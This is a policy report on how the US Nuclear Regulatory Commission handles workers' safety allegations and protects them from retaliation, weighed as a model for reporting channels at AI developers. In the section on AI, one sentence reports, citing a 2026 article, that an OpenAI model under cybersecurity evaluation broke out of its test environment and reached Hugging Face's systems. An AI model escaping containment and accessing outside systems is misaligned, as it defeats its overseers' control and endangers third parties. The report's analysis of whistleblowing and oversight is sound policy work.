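# The NRC Allegation Program as a model for reporting safety concerns at AI developers

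## What the NRC Allegation Program is and why it is raised for AI

The NRC Allegation Program is the system through which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives safety concerns from nuclear workers and the public and decides what to do about them. The NRC is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and users of radioactive materials. Anyone may bring it a concern without going through the company involved. NRC staff try to keep the person's identity from the company, look into the concern, and can act against an employer that punishes a worker for raising it.

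Since 2024, employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have asked for a safe way to report concerns outside their company. The NRC Allegation Program has provided roughly that for decades in another hazardous industry. Whether a regulator could run something similar for AI depends on how the program works in detail and how much of it relies on conditions specific to nuclear regulation.

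### Who may report, and what counts as an allegation

The NRC sets out the program's rules in Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations* (2024). The directive defines an allegation as a claim that something in an NRC-regulated activity is improper or inadequate, whose truth has not been established. For example, a technician who tells the NRC that a crew signed off on an inspection it never did has made an allegation, and it remains one until the agency has evaluated it. A single allegation may contain several concerns.

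The concern does not have to describe a violation. The directive gives the example of a plant where people hesitate to raise safety problems. No regulation requires a healthy climate for raising concerns, so the NRC cannot issue a Notice of Violation, but it still treats a report of this hesitation as an allegation because other faults at the plant may go unreported.

An alleger is any person or organization that submits an allegation, including anonymously. The term also covers people who never contacted the NRC, because the agency can open a file on a nuclear safety claim that one of its employees comes across in a newspaper, broadcast or social media post. The NRC takes in any concern that meets the definition of an allegation, however minor or unproven. A "licensee" is a company or body that holds or has applied for an NRC license. For the purposes of the directive, the term also includes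 contractors, subcontractors and vendors, so the program covers complaints about a supplier's work.

The NRC does not treat routine official conversations between plant staff and its inspectors as allegations. It also excludes problems that the company has already logged in its corrective action program, the internal system for recording and fixing faults, unless the person raising the problem can say why the company is mishandling it. Ordinary workplace safety concerns go to the licensee and, where appropriate, to the Labor Department's safety agency. Concerns about misconduct by NRC staff go to the NRC's Inspector General. States that have taken over the regulation of certain radioactive materials by agreement with the NRC handle concerns about their own licensees. These exclusions reserve the program for problems that the normal channels missed or handled badly.

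### Why a regulator with inspectors wants reports from workers

The NRC has its own inspectors, including resident inspectors assigned to particular plants, but it also wants to hear from workers. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, a public summary from March 2023, describes the knowledge and experience of nuclear workers as "the first line of defense against accidents". The NRC encourages workers to go to their employer first because it holds licensees primarily responsible for safety, but it does not require them to.

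The case for collecting workers' reports seems to be that they can reveal problems inspections miss. Inspectors look at a sample of the work, at certain times, and much of what they look at is paperwork. The person who did the job knows whether the paperwork is true. If a supervisor pressures a worker to skip a step, an inspection may find no trace of it. Reports also help the NRC target its inspections. Under the directive, managers tell resident inspectors about open allegations and past trends at their plant, but leave out the alleger's name unless the inspector is assigned to evaluate the concern. When an employer punishes one worker for raising a concern, others may keep quiet, which the NRC calls a chilling effect.

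People inside the plants use the program. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists the number of allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources by calendar year, from January 2022 to September 2026. Most operating sites produce a handful a year, but there are exceptions. At Palisades in Michigan, a shut plant that its owner set out to restart, the count rose from 1 in 2022 to 12 in the first nine months of 2026. At the two new Vogtle reactors in Georgia, it fell from 29 in 2022 to 2 in 2026, as construction ended and operation began. St. Lucie in Florida went from 4 to 21 and back to 3 within three years. These counts are a poor measure of plant safety, because a high number can mean that a plant has more problems or that its workers trust the program more.

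### Origins

Nuclear workers who raise safety concerns have had legal protection since November 1978, when Public Law 95-601 added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The section barred nuclear employers from retaliating against these workers and gave them a remedy through the Department of Labor. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 renumbered it as Section 211, the number still in use.

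In January 1994, an NRC review team reported on how well the agency protected allegers against retaliation (NUREG-1499). Two policy statements followed in May 1996. The first, issued on May 14, concerned the freedom of nuclear employees to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, so it was mainly about how licensees run their workplaces. The second, issued on May 23, covered the NRC's own conduct in protecting the identity of allegers and confidential sources. The 2024 directive still lists both statements as references.

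The best-known case of the period is Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, a senior engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, objected that the plant routinely moved Unit 1's whole core of hot fuel into the storage pool during refueling, a practice outside the plant's safety analysis. He eventually took the matter to the NRC. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996 and faulted both the company and the NRC. In October 1996, with all three reactors idle, the NRC ordered the company to bring in an independent third party to oversee its handling of employees' safety concerns. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

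Millstone is an awkward founding story for anyone who wants to copy the program, because it took a magazine cover to bring the case to national attention, even though the statute was seventeen years old and the agency had finished its review. The case does show that the NRC had considerable power over the company once it acted, since the company could not run its reactors without the agency's consent. Millstone's two remaining reactors now look unremarkable in the NRC's figures, with ten allegations from onsite sources between January 2022 and September 2026.

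### Who runs the program, and the 2026 reorganization

The NRC moved the program from the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses reactors, to the Office of Enforcement, a transfer recorded in a November 2005 rule (NRC, 2005). The 2024 directive describes the structure that developed after the move. The director of enforcement appointed an Agency Allegation Advisor, who wrote the guidance, assessed each region's work every two years and reported on trends annually. Each regional office and main headquarters office had an Office Allegation Coordinator, who kept the files, and an Allegation Review Board, a panel of managers and staff that judged how serious each allegation was and decided how to evaluate it. The Office of Investigations looked into suspected wrongdoing, meaning willful violations.

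On February 4, 2026, the NRC announced a reorganization that would break up much of this structure, and it published the details in April (NRC 2026). In *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, the law firm Morgan Lewis ranks it as the agency's most significant reorganization since 1987. The April plan, NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, would put a new office of that name in charge of reactor inspection and the four regional administrators. The Office of Enforcement would no longer be a separate office, and its enforcement and allegation staff would be split between the new office and the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards, which handles materials and waste. The Office of Investigations, separate since 1982, would become a division under the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector.

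The NRC's stated reasons for the reorganization have little to do with allegations. In *Changes Ahead*, the NRC cites the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which both push it toward faster licensing, and says it wants a single point of accountability in each line of business. Its operations director, Mike King, added in Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026) that putting the regions under one office should make reactor oversight more consistent among them. For the allegation staff, the NRC expects licensing, inspection and enforcement to work more closely together. It concedes that the split "may reduce some efficiencies of maintaining a centralized" enforcement office and relies on strong oversight to keep practice consistent. On investigations, it notes that about 70 percent of the work already concerned reactors.

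The agency has since carried out the plan. A later page with the same title, NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, describes a working office with an acting director, a Division of Investigations, an Allegations and Enforcement Branch, and Allegations Teams that process concerns centrally for several headquarters offices. The program is therefore less scattered than the April plan suggested. In a September 18 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democratic appropriators, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, wrote that the NRC had "completed a reorganization". They asked whether the agency had weighed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight, but none of their seventeen requests mentions allegations.

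The change partly undoes the independence the program gained in 2005. The NRC calls the new office a successor to the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, so the people who oversee reactors are again responsible for allegations. An investigator who suspects wrongdoing at a reactor now answers to the same director as that reactor's inspectors. Under the 2024 directive, the two worked in separate offices, and a dispute over whether to investigate could go up to the agency's senior management. The new structure is only months old, and nothing so far indicates that it has changed the outcome of a case. But Morgan Lewis also points to cuts in inspection resources, and a regulator that inspects less relies more on workers' reports.

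### Why the question arises for AI

The argument for worker reports carries over to AI fairly directly, and may be stronger there. A nuclear inspector can walk through the plant, but an AI model under development is visible almost only to the staff who train and test it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that these staff will often be the only people with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Outside audits and safety tests before release can also provide information, but most such sources were not mandatory in the United States when Bullock and Arnold wrote. Serious risks could also emerge before release, while a company is using a model only internally, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a recent case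 in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it legally unclear what would have happened to an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government.

AI employees first made the demand publicly in 2024. That spring it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticize the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fell short because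 they cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". They also asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" by which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. *Call on AI Companies*, a later appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, repeats this demand. In July 2024, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI insiders filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

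If an open letter like the one of June 2024 had concerned a reactor, NRC staff could have opened a file on it even if no signatory had contacted the agency. The NRC also hears concerns about conduct that breaks no rule. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter, but the concern must still relate to an activity that the NRC regulates.

Most proposals for AI nonetheless draw on other precedents. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose an industry-wide office that would receive and investigate tips, much as the NRC does. Their models are the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, so an award requires a violation and a fine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) starts from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal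 employees. Bullock and Arnold mention federal employees and railroad workers, and Sayidali and colleagues draw on financial law. EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Whistleblower Protections* names the NRC program, but only in one row of a table of precedents, with the remark that it "prevented safety violations". A brief search found no proposal that applies the nuclear model to AI in detail, so the detailed comparison here is this report's own.

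## How a concern is handled from receipt to closure

### Intake and the first 30 days

Take again the technician who reports that a crew signed off on a skipped inspection. Under the NRC's Management Directive 8.8, the technician can raise this with any NRC employee, in person or by phone, email or letter. The agency trains all its staff to recognize an allegation, normally within 30 days of their starting work. The employee asks for as much detail as possible, explains how far the NRC can protect the technician's identity, and makes clear that nothing is off the record. However minor the concern, the employee should write it up and pass it to an Office Allegation Coordinator within five calendar days, without keeping a copy. (These titles come from the 2024 directive, which predates the 2026 reorganization.)

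The coordinator gives the allegation a number, and staff can retrieve the file only by that number. They may not enter the technician's name in the tracking database. NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) also prohibits a separate list that matches allegation numbers to names.

Staff normally do not check the claim or mention it to the company until an Allegation Review Board has met. The board should meet within 30 days of the NRC receiving the allegation. It consists of a senior manager as chair, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. If the concern suggests wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and a lawyer should also attend. The chair makes the final decision on how to evaluate each concern and by when.

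The technician should normally receive an acknowledgment letter within the same 30 days. The letter restates the concerns so the technician can correct any misunderstanding early. While the evaluation is open, the NRC should send a status letter at least every 180 days. The board meets again after six months and about every four months after that, unless the only remaining work is an investigation or is being done by another agency.

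### When the danger is immediate

The NRC has a faster process for an overriding safety issue, a concern that may pose an immediate or significant threat to public health, safety or security. The employee's supervisor and the coordinator initially judge whether an allegation qualifies. If it does, managers can act before any board meets. Staff normally tell the licensee by phone or in person and confirm it in writing, even if they would otherwise withhold the matter from the licensee. They try to inform the alleger but do not wait for a reply. If an investigation of wrongdoing is also pending, the office director must decide whether the danger justifies alerting the licensee, which could compromise the investigation.

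### Who learns the alleger's name

Within the NRC, only staff who need the alleger's name to do their work should learn it, and staff should black it out of documents where practical. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* (Lochbaum, 2013), which a nuclear safety specialist wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a stricter practice in which the inspectors who look into an allegation do not know its source. Under the directive, however, inspectors assigned to a concern may get the name if they need it.

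The NRC neither confirms nor denies to the company that someone is an alleger. Inspectors can examine the crew's work without revealing why, and their report should discuss the problem without mentioning an allegation. NRC staff need approval from a regional administrator or headquarters office director to tell a licensee that an inspection stems from an allegation.

Someone who is still unwilling to talk can ask for confidential-source status, a formal promise of protection that the NRC usually puts in a signed agreement. The agency grants it sparingly, when it cannot otherwise get the information or the circumstances are unusual, and never for retaliation complaints. To avoid exposing the source, staff may then use plain envelopes, non-government return addresses, and rental cars. Even in an emergency, staff need the source's consent to give the name to the company. If the source refuses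 or cannot be reached, the Commission that heads the agency decides.

If a report is anonymous, the NRC usually has no way to ask a follow-up question or send a closure letter. The alleger can still call back for updates by giving an agreed code phrase. If an anonymous caller's number is visible, staff should record it, tell the caller they have it, and ask whether they may use it if public safety requires.

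All allegers should hear early on that the NRC may have to disclose their identity in these circumstances:

- An overriding safety issue makes disclosure necessary.
- A court or NRC adjudicatory body orders it, or the NRC must inform Congress or another federal or state agency.
- A hearing on an enforcement matter requires it.
- An investigation of wrongdoing requires it.
- The Freedom of Information Act compels it.
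- The alleger has done something that defeats the purpose of the protection.

The NRC may also release a name if the alleger does not object, and it always identifies the worker when it investigates a retaliation complaint. In most other cases, the office director must approve the release. Investigators of wrongdoing do not need that approval unless the alleger has confidential-source status. These investigators handle cases like the technician's claim about a false sign-off.

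### Inspect, investigate or ask the company

NRC staff can evaluate a concern through an inspection or a technical review. If the concern involves a possible willful violation, the board can seek an investigation, for which staff should draft a notice of the suspected violation. The investigators then spend up to 90 days on a preliminary review. They can close the case if the alleged conduct, even if it happened, would not break a rule. So although the program accepts concerns about conduct that breaks no rule, its strongest tool, investigation, depends on a rule that may have been broken.

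The board can also send the licensee a request for information, asking the company in a letter to look into the concern and report back. The NRC wants its staff to do this "whenever possible and appropriate" because the company is primarily responsible for safety, has the people, equipment and records, and can fix a problem quickly. The company's answer also helps the NRC see how it treats employees' concerns.

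Four conditions normally rule out a request, unless there is an overriding safety issue:

- The NRC cannot give the company enough detail without exposing the alleger, and the alleger has not accepted that risk.
- The company could use what it learns to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior management or the people who would receive the letter, so that an independent and effective evaluation is unlikely.
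- The concern came from a federal or state agency that does not approve of sharing it.

The letter leaves out the alleger's name and any other identifying details. This is difficult because a supervisor may be able to work out who was there from the description of a skipped inspection alone. Staff should try to tell a known alleger before sending the letter, and the board should consider any objection.

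In its reply, the company must explain who did the review, how independent and qualified they were, and why it interviewed the number of people it did. NRC staff then check the reply and should verify some of it by other means. They might confirm that the cited procedures exist and apply, compare the reply with recent inspection results, or do their own inspection. If the review was poor, they can ask for another or take over the review themselves.

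### Closing the file

The coordinator cannot close an allegation until staff have reached a conclusion on each concern in it. The closure letter addresses each concern in turn. If the company supplied the answer, the letter also describes the NRC's own check. Staff may conclude that the alleger's facts are right but show no safety problem or violation. They can also close a concern because they have too little information to decide. Allegers who report security weaknesses learn less. If the weakness could exist at many plants, the letter repeats the concern and gives no findings.

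An alleger who thinks the NRC's answer is wrong can write back. A review board must then discuss the objection, and the NRC should normally reply within 30 days, but the reply comes from the office that closed the case. If an allegation is still open while a license is pending, staff must assess the allegation's safety significance and recommend whether the NRC should delay or restrict the license.

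### Peach Bottom, 2007

In March 2007 a former security manager at Exelon's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania wrote to the NRC inspectors stationed there. He said that guards working for the contractor Wackenhut were exhausted from overtime and 12-hour shifts, napped on duty and woke one another for radio checks. He said Exelon's managers knew about this and the guards were afraid to speak up. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell either company about the letter, and suggested ways to catch the guards covertly, including cameras in the guard towers and the staging area.

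According to a later account by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, a review board in Region I, the NRC office responsible for the plant, met twice and found no immediate safety issue, partly because earlier allegations about the guards had not been confirmed. The engineer who checked that history admitted that the manager's previous complaints, all unsubstantiated, may have made him less sensitive to the new one. On April 30 the region sent the concerns to Exelon in a letter that left out the guards waking one another and the advice to watch the staging area.

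Exelon's two investigators concentrated on the towers and never visited the staging area, or ready room. They interviewed five managers and nine guards and found nothing to support the concerns. An NRC security inspector doubted that some of the checks Exelon described would catch a sleeping guard. He phoned the plant about the radio checks and was satisfied with the answer. On August 22, the NRC's regional office closed the file as unsubstantiated.

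Nineteen days later, a WCBS television reporter told the region about a video of inattentive guards at the plant. A review board met the same day and judged the matter potentially serious, although the reporter gave fewer details than the manager had. A guard had filmed his colleagues in the ready room four times between March and August. An NRC inspection team found that ten guards had been inattentive, but concluded that this had not significantly degraded the plant's overall security. All ten worked on the same shift, which had been off duty when Exelon did its interviews.

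The agency's two reviews of the case reached different conclusions. The Inspector General found that the region had disregarded the directive by sending Exelon allegations about Exelon's own management. Two of the three concerns were of this kind. The region had also made almost no attempt to verify Exelon's reply. The region's security inspectors began a week-long inspection at Peach Bottom on the day it wrote to Exelon, but nobody asked them to look into the letter.

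NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), a lessons-learned review overseen by Region I's own deputy administrator, is milder. It concluded that the region had followed its process on two of the three concerns. On the third, that managers knew officers were sleeping, it found that staff should have examined Exelon's answer more thoroughly, but that doing so probably would not have changed the outcome.

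Some evidence supports that doubt. Guards denied knowing about the naps when the NRC's team interviewed them, and the resident inspectors found nobody asleep during extra checks after the reporter's call. But the region told Exelon about the call that same day, so the guards may have been more careful by then. The manager also told the Inspector General that he could have named guards who would confirm his account. The region honored his request not to be contacted, but a conversation with him might have made a difference.

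The case reached the Inspector General through the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In a September 2007 letter to the NRC's chairman, POGO (2007) accused Region I of knowing about the problem and ignoring it. The group wanted the region investigated and kept off the team going to the plant.

In a letter after a panel discussion in February 2009, POGO criticized the practice of referring concerns to companies. Under the 1999 directive then in force, staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the licensee. POGO wanted "as few allegations as possible" referred, except where a company had to act at once. It argued mainly that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management. People who go to the NRC have often already raised the concern with the company or are afraid of it, and the NRC can compel testimony, which the company cannot.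 POGO accepted that the agency would need more staff and money under its proposal. It also objected to the NRC using earlier unsubstantiated allegations to discredit new ones, a practice similar to what the engineer in Region I described.

The NRC made some changes quickly. By November 2007, resident inspectors at all plants were making random, unannounced visits to security posts, the NRC (2007) reported in a letter. The NRC's 2010 revision of the directive incorporated recommendations from a panel of senior executives on handling such allegations. Its policy statement referred to requesting information about "selected allegations, if appropriate".

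Several rules in the 2024 directive address what went wrong at Peach Bottom. Staff should normally try once more to speak to an alleger who has asked for no contact, the company must justify its choice of interviews, and the NRC should verify part of the company's answer. But POGO did not get the reversal it wanted, and one safeguard may have become weaker. According to the Inspector General, the 1999 directive ruled out referring allegations against "licensee management", while the 2024 text says "senior licensee management". A region could probably still send a letter like the manager's to the company, though it would have to do more before accepting the reply.

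### How many allegations, and how many hold up

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. The annual figure ranged from about 170 to 270 between 2020 and 2024. Each allegation typically contains one to three concerns, and the number of concerns fell by 12 percent in 2024. These totals include suspected wrongdoing that NRC staff noticed or companies reported, so they are not a count of whistleblowers. Company reports made up 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024.

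The caseload is small for a federal agency, but it takes considerable management time. Region I alone convened about 350 review boards in 2007, according to the NRC review team. The NRC does not appear to have published an annual report for 2025, although it has kept updating its statistical tables.

Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated an average of about 22 percent of reactor concerns and 47 percent of materials concerns. The reactor rate peaked at 26 percent in 2023 and fell to 18 percent in 2024. The materials rate fell from 56 to 39 percent over the same two years, but some of the 2024 concerns were still open when the NRC counted them.

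The gap between reactors and materials is probably due partly to the kinds of concerns involved. Many materials allegations in recent years were about unlicensed online sales of products containing radioactive material, such as gunsights. An NRC employee can check a sales listing and a license fairly easily, but it is much harder to establish whether a manager pressured a reactor crew.

The program does find real problems. The NRC substantiates roughly one reactor concern in five, which is a substantial share for a program that accepts every concern within its remit. The other four are not necessarily false, since some lack enough detail for staff to reach a conclusion and others are factually correct but reveal no violation or safety problem. The NRC recorded the Peach Bottom letter as unsubstantiated, although its central claim was true. The rate depends on how thoroughly the NRC investigates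 as well as on how accurate the allegers are, so a regulator that sent every concern to the company and accepted the answer would probably report a low rate.

The rate also does not measure how serious the problems were. Lochbaum imagines one plant with twenty substantiated allegations about late paperwork and another with two about a reactor in dangerous disrepair. Enforcement is a slightly better guide to seriousness. NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists about 130 substantiated allegations at operating reactors, received from January 2022 to June 2026, that led to a violation, an order or another regulatory response. However, one response can cover several allegations about the same matter.

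Lochbaum gives most weight to how quickly the NRC resolves allegations. In 2013 he thought the agency was largely meeting its 180-day goal because few old cases were still open. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* shows about 80 open allegations at operating reactors in June 2026.

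## How workers are protected from retaliation

Suppose a technician reports a false sign-off, and two months later a manager moves the technician to a lesser job. The Department of Labor can order the employer to restore the technician's job and lost pay. The NRC can penalize the employer but does not compensate the technician.

### Two separate tracks

The technician can seek a personal remedy under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. According to the NRC directive on allegations, a worker must file a written complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation or of receiving notice of it. If the department finds that the employer retaliated, the worker can get remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. State agency employees may not have this option, and the NRC refers most federal employees to the bodies that handle federal personnel complaints.

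The NRC's own track is based on its employee protection rules, which are 10 CFR 50.7 for reactors and parallel rules for other kinds of licensee. The rules forbid what the NRC calls discrimination, an adverse action that an employer takes against an employee at least partly because of protected activity. An adverse action can be a dismissal, a missed bonus, a lower appraisal or a verbal reprimand. Protected activity includes telling the employer or the NRC about a suspected violation, refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem, and testifying before Congress.

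The rules may not protect workers for every concern they can report. The NRC accepts allegations about conduct that breaks no rule, but it defines protected activity as activity related to requirements under two nuclear statutes. Its list of examples of protected activity is not exhaustive, so a worker who reports a danger that no rule covers may still be protected, though the directive does not guarantee it.

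The NRC can finish its case before the Department of Labor does and act independently. If a worker complains only to the department, the NRC gets a copy of the complaint and opens an allegation on the safety concern behind it. NRC staff also help the department's investigators get into plants and may supply witnesses.

Reporting retaliation to the NRC does not pause the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Department of Labor. NRC investigations can take up to a year, so a worker who waits for the result before filing could lose the chance of reinstatement and back pay.

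### What a worker has to show

The NRC does not investigate every complaint of retaliation. An Allegation Review Board, advised by an agency lawyer, first decides whether the worker has made a prima facie showing, meaning that the worker's facts support a reasonable inference of retaliation. The worker must give facts indicating that:

1. the worker engaged in protected activity;
2. the employer took an adverse action against the worker;
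3. the people responsible for that action knew about the protected activity;
4. the protected activity was at least part of the reason for the action.

The technician can probably show the first two easily. The third is harder if the NRC has kept the technician's name from the company, because the manager may not have known who complained. It is easier to show for a worker who raised the problem with a supervisor first. The fourth concerns the manager's motive, which a worker usually has to infer from evidence such as timing. The worker does not have to prove any of this yet, but must make the discrimination complaint personally, since the NRC does not treat a third party's claim of discrimination as an allegation.

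### Mediation, investigation and enforcement

If the worker makes the showing, the NRC normally offers early mediation before it investigates. A neutral mediator tries to help the worker and the employer settle, and either side can leave at any time. The company's own dispute resolution program can serve the same purpose. If the worker and the employer reach an acceptable settlement, the NRC neither investigates nor takes enforcement action.

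The NRC argues in its 2024 trends report that a voluntary settlement can limit the damage to a workplace faster than an investigation can. That is plausible, but when a case settles, nobody establishes whether the manager retaliated. Coworkers who saw the technician lose the job may never learn how the dispute ended.

If mediation fails, or the company does not respond to the offer, NRC staff check that the worker still wants an investigation and pass the case to the agency's investigators. If the worker does not respond, the board considers closing the complaint. When investigators substantiate a complaint, they inform the Department of Justice, which can consider a criminal prosecution. The NRC may hold a conference with the company before deciding on enforcement, or enter a separate mediation with the company.

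### Why the NRC has to name the worker

NRC inspectors can check whether a sign-off was false without revealing that anyone reported it. Investigators cannot do the same for retaliation, because they have to find out why the employer treated a particular worker badly, which means asking the manager about that worker. The NRC therefore tells workers who complain of retaliation that it will give their names to the licensee, and to the contractor if a contractor is accused.

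A worker who fears retaliation can also ask the NRC for help before it happens. If the fear is reasonable and the worker agrees to be named, the NRC can warn the company's senior managers in a closed meeting, a phone call or an unpublished letter. It tells them that it knows about the matter, that it will be watching, and what the consequences of retaliation would be. This is the only part of the process aimed at preventing a specific act of retaliation, and it too requires the worker to give up anonymity.

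### Clauses that restrict reporting

An employer could offer the technician money to settle on condition that the technician never contacts the NRC again. To prevent this, NRC lawyers review settlements for terms that conflict with the employee protection rules. They check agreements from the NRC's early mediation, from companies' own programs, and from the Department of Labor. A settlement ends the NRC's case only if it contains no such terms.

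In 1998 the NRC issued a notice stating that its regulations prohibit agreements that restrict or discourage protected activity. But the agency's lawyers would probably miss a private severance agreement unless the worker showed it to the NRC.

### The 2024 figures

Retaliation is a common complaint. Discrimination was the largest category of reactor concerns in 2024, according to the NRC, although wrongdoing was larger with its subcategories, such as falsification and counterfeit parts, included. Only 41 percent of the reactor discrimination concerns met the prima facie test, up from 39 percent in 2023.

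In 2024, the NRC made 18 offers of early mediation, and 8 led to an agreement to mediate. Only one case mediated that year had settled by mid-April 2025, and it came from an allegation made before 2024. Two others were still open. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination complaints workers made in 2024. It may still substantiate some, since most of those that warranted investigation were still open, but some of the complaints were already as much as sixteen months old.

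Withdrawals are more worrying. The NRC had closed 26 percent of the concerns that met the prima facie test, and in 83 percent of those closed cases the worker had withdrawn after an offer of mediation or an investigation. Workers therefore withdrew about one in five of all the concerns that met the test. The NRC does not say why they withdrew. Some may have found another job or reached an agreement with their employer, while others may have been afraid to continue.

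These figures do not show how often nuclear employers retaliate. The 59 percent of concerns that failed the test could include both ordinary workplace grievances and real retaliation by managers who left no evidence of what they knew. The figures also leave out reinstatements and back pay won through the Department of Labor, so the protection as a whole may work better than the NRC's part. The only evidence on this is weak. When the department or a court finds discrimination, the NRC may write to the company about the effect on other workers, and it sent no such letters in 2024.

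The NRC's track seems to be a limited deterrent. A manager who punished a worker in 2024 had little reason to expect a quick finding from the NRC, although a year-long investigation may itself be unpleasant enough to discourage some managers.

### Looking for a chilled work environment

When the chilling effect spreads beyond isolated individuals, for example to a whole shift crew or department, the NRC calls the result a chilled work environment. To look for one, inspectors interview workers and review the company's employee concerns program, an internal channel for people who do not want to go through their managers. One objective of the NRC's current procedure for inspecting how plants find and fix problems is to confirm that they have a safety-conscious work environment (NRC, 2026).

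The NRC also counts allegations. Each year it takes the median number per operating reactor site from onsite sources, among whom it counts anonymous allegers on the assumption that they work at the site. It then looks more closely at any site whose count is well above the median. Bigger sites get a higher threshold because more workers tend to produce more allegations. In 2024 the median was 3, which gives these thresholds:

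| Type of site | Multiple of the median | Closer review in 2024 if the count exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Two units, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 9 |
| Three units, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Two sites, each with two units, exceeded their thresholds. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 allegations, a count the NRC has since raised to 21, and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11. Sequoyah in Tennessee, also a two-unit site, had 8 and did not exceed its threshold.

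The rule is simple and takes little work to apply, but it can identify problems only at plants whose workers are willing to go to the NRC. If workers are too frightened to do so, the count stays low and the plant appears to have no problem. The rule also works best for large workplaces. The NRC does not publish counts for most small users of radioactive materials, because their employers could more easily work out who had complained.

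### Saint Lucie and Quad Cities

The NRC received 20 allegations about the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in 2024, up from 4 the year before. The 2024 allegations included ten concerns about a chilling effect and six about discrimination. The NRC assessed the plant's work environment twice and reached opposite conclusions.

In an inspection that ended in June 2024, a team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. It concluded that people felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although most of the 12 were hesitant to take nuclear safety concerns to the employee concerns program. The team interviewed no one from operations, the department that runs the reactors and was the subject of most of the chilling-effect concerns.

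A separate team, led by a specialist in safety culture, interviewed about 75 people in operations. It found that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled work environment and most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The first team was probably right about the people it interviewed, but it wrongly generalized from them to the whole plant. Exelon had made a similar mistake when it cleared Peach Bottom after interviewing the wrong shift of guards.

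The NRC closed all six discrimination complaints at Saint Lucie as unsubstantiated, and a third of the workers chose not to pursue theirs. Half of the complaints involved operations, where the NRC had found that managers were frightening people into silence. The managers may have had legitimate reasons for each action, but the result also suggests that retaliation is hard to prove in an individual case. The company's employee concerns program received no discrimination complaints, so a regulator relying on the company's records would have missed them.

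When the NRC finds a chilled work environment that needs correcting, it typically sends the company a chilling effect letter to make sure the company acts. It sent none in 2024, despite its finding at Saint Lucie, and does not explain why in its report for that year. It did follow up with inspections in December 2024 and March 2025. In March, inspectors spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems.

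At Quad Cities, by contrast, inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people and judged the environment for raising concerns adequate. Allegations rose from 3 to 11, but only one claimed a chilled environment, and it was too vague to evaluate. The NRC gives two incompatible accounts of what happened to the plant's four discrimination complaints from 2024. In the first account, two are still open and two failed the prima facie test. In the second, the NRC investigated one without substantiating it, mediation settled another, and one is still open.

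### Palisades, 2026

In October 2026, the NRC sent a chilling effect letter to Holtec International, the company restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan. The plant's allegation count had risen from 3 in 2024 to 8 in 2025 and 12 by the end of September 2026. The NRC table covers only onsite sources, so complaints from neighbors or campaign groups do not explain the rise. A growing workforce might explain some of it, since a plant preparing to restart needs more people than a closed one. Even so, the 2025 count would already have exceeded the 2024 threshold for a one-unit site.

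Three NRC inspectors examined the work environment at Palisades between July 20 and September 3, 2026. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the October 13 letter presenting the results, reports that most workers felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But the agency found a chilled work environment in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, where employees hesitated to use all the available ways of raising concerns. Holtec's managers had information from their own corrective action and employee concerns programs that could have alerted them to the problem, and the steps they had taken had not worked.

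The inspectors found no violations, and the NRC ordered nothing. It requested that Holtec:

- tell the plant's workers about the letter;
- have an independent organization evaluate the environment for raising concerns;
- send the NRC a plan for that evaluation within 30 days, including how Holtec would check whether the problem extended to other departments.

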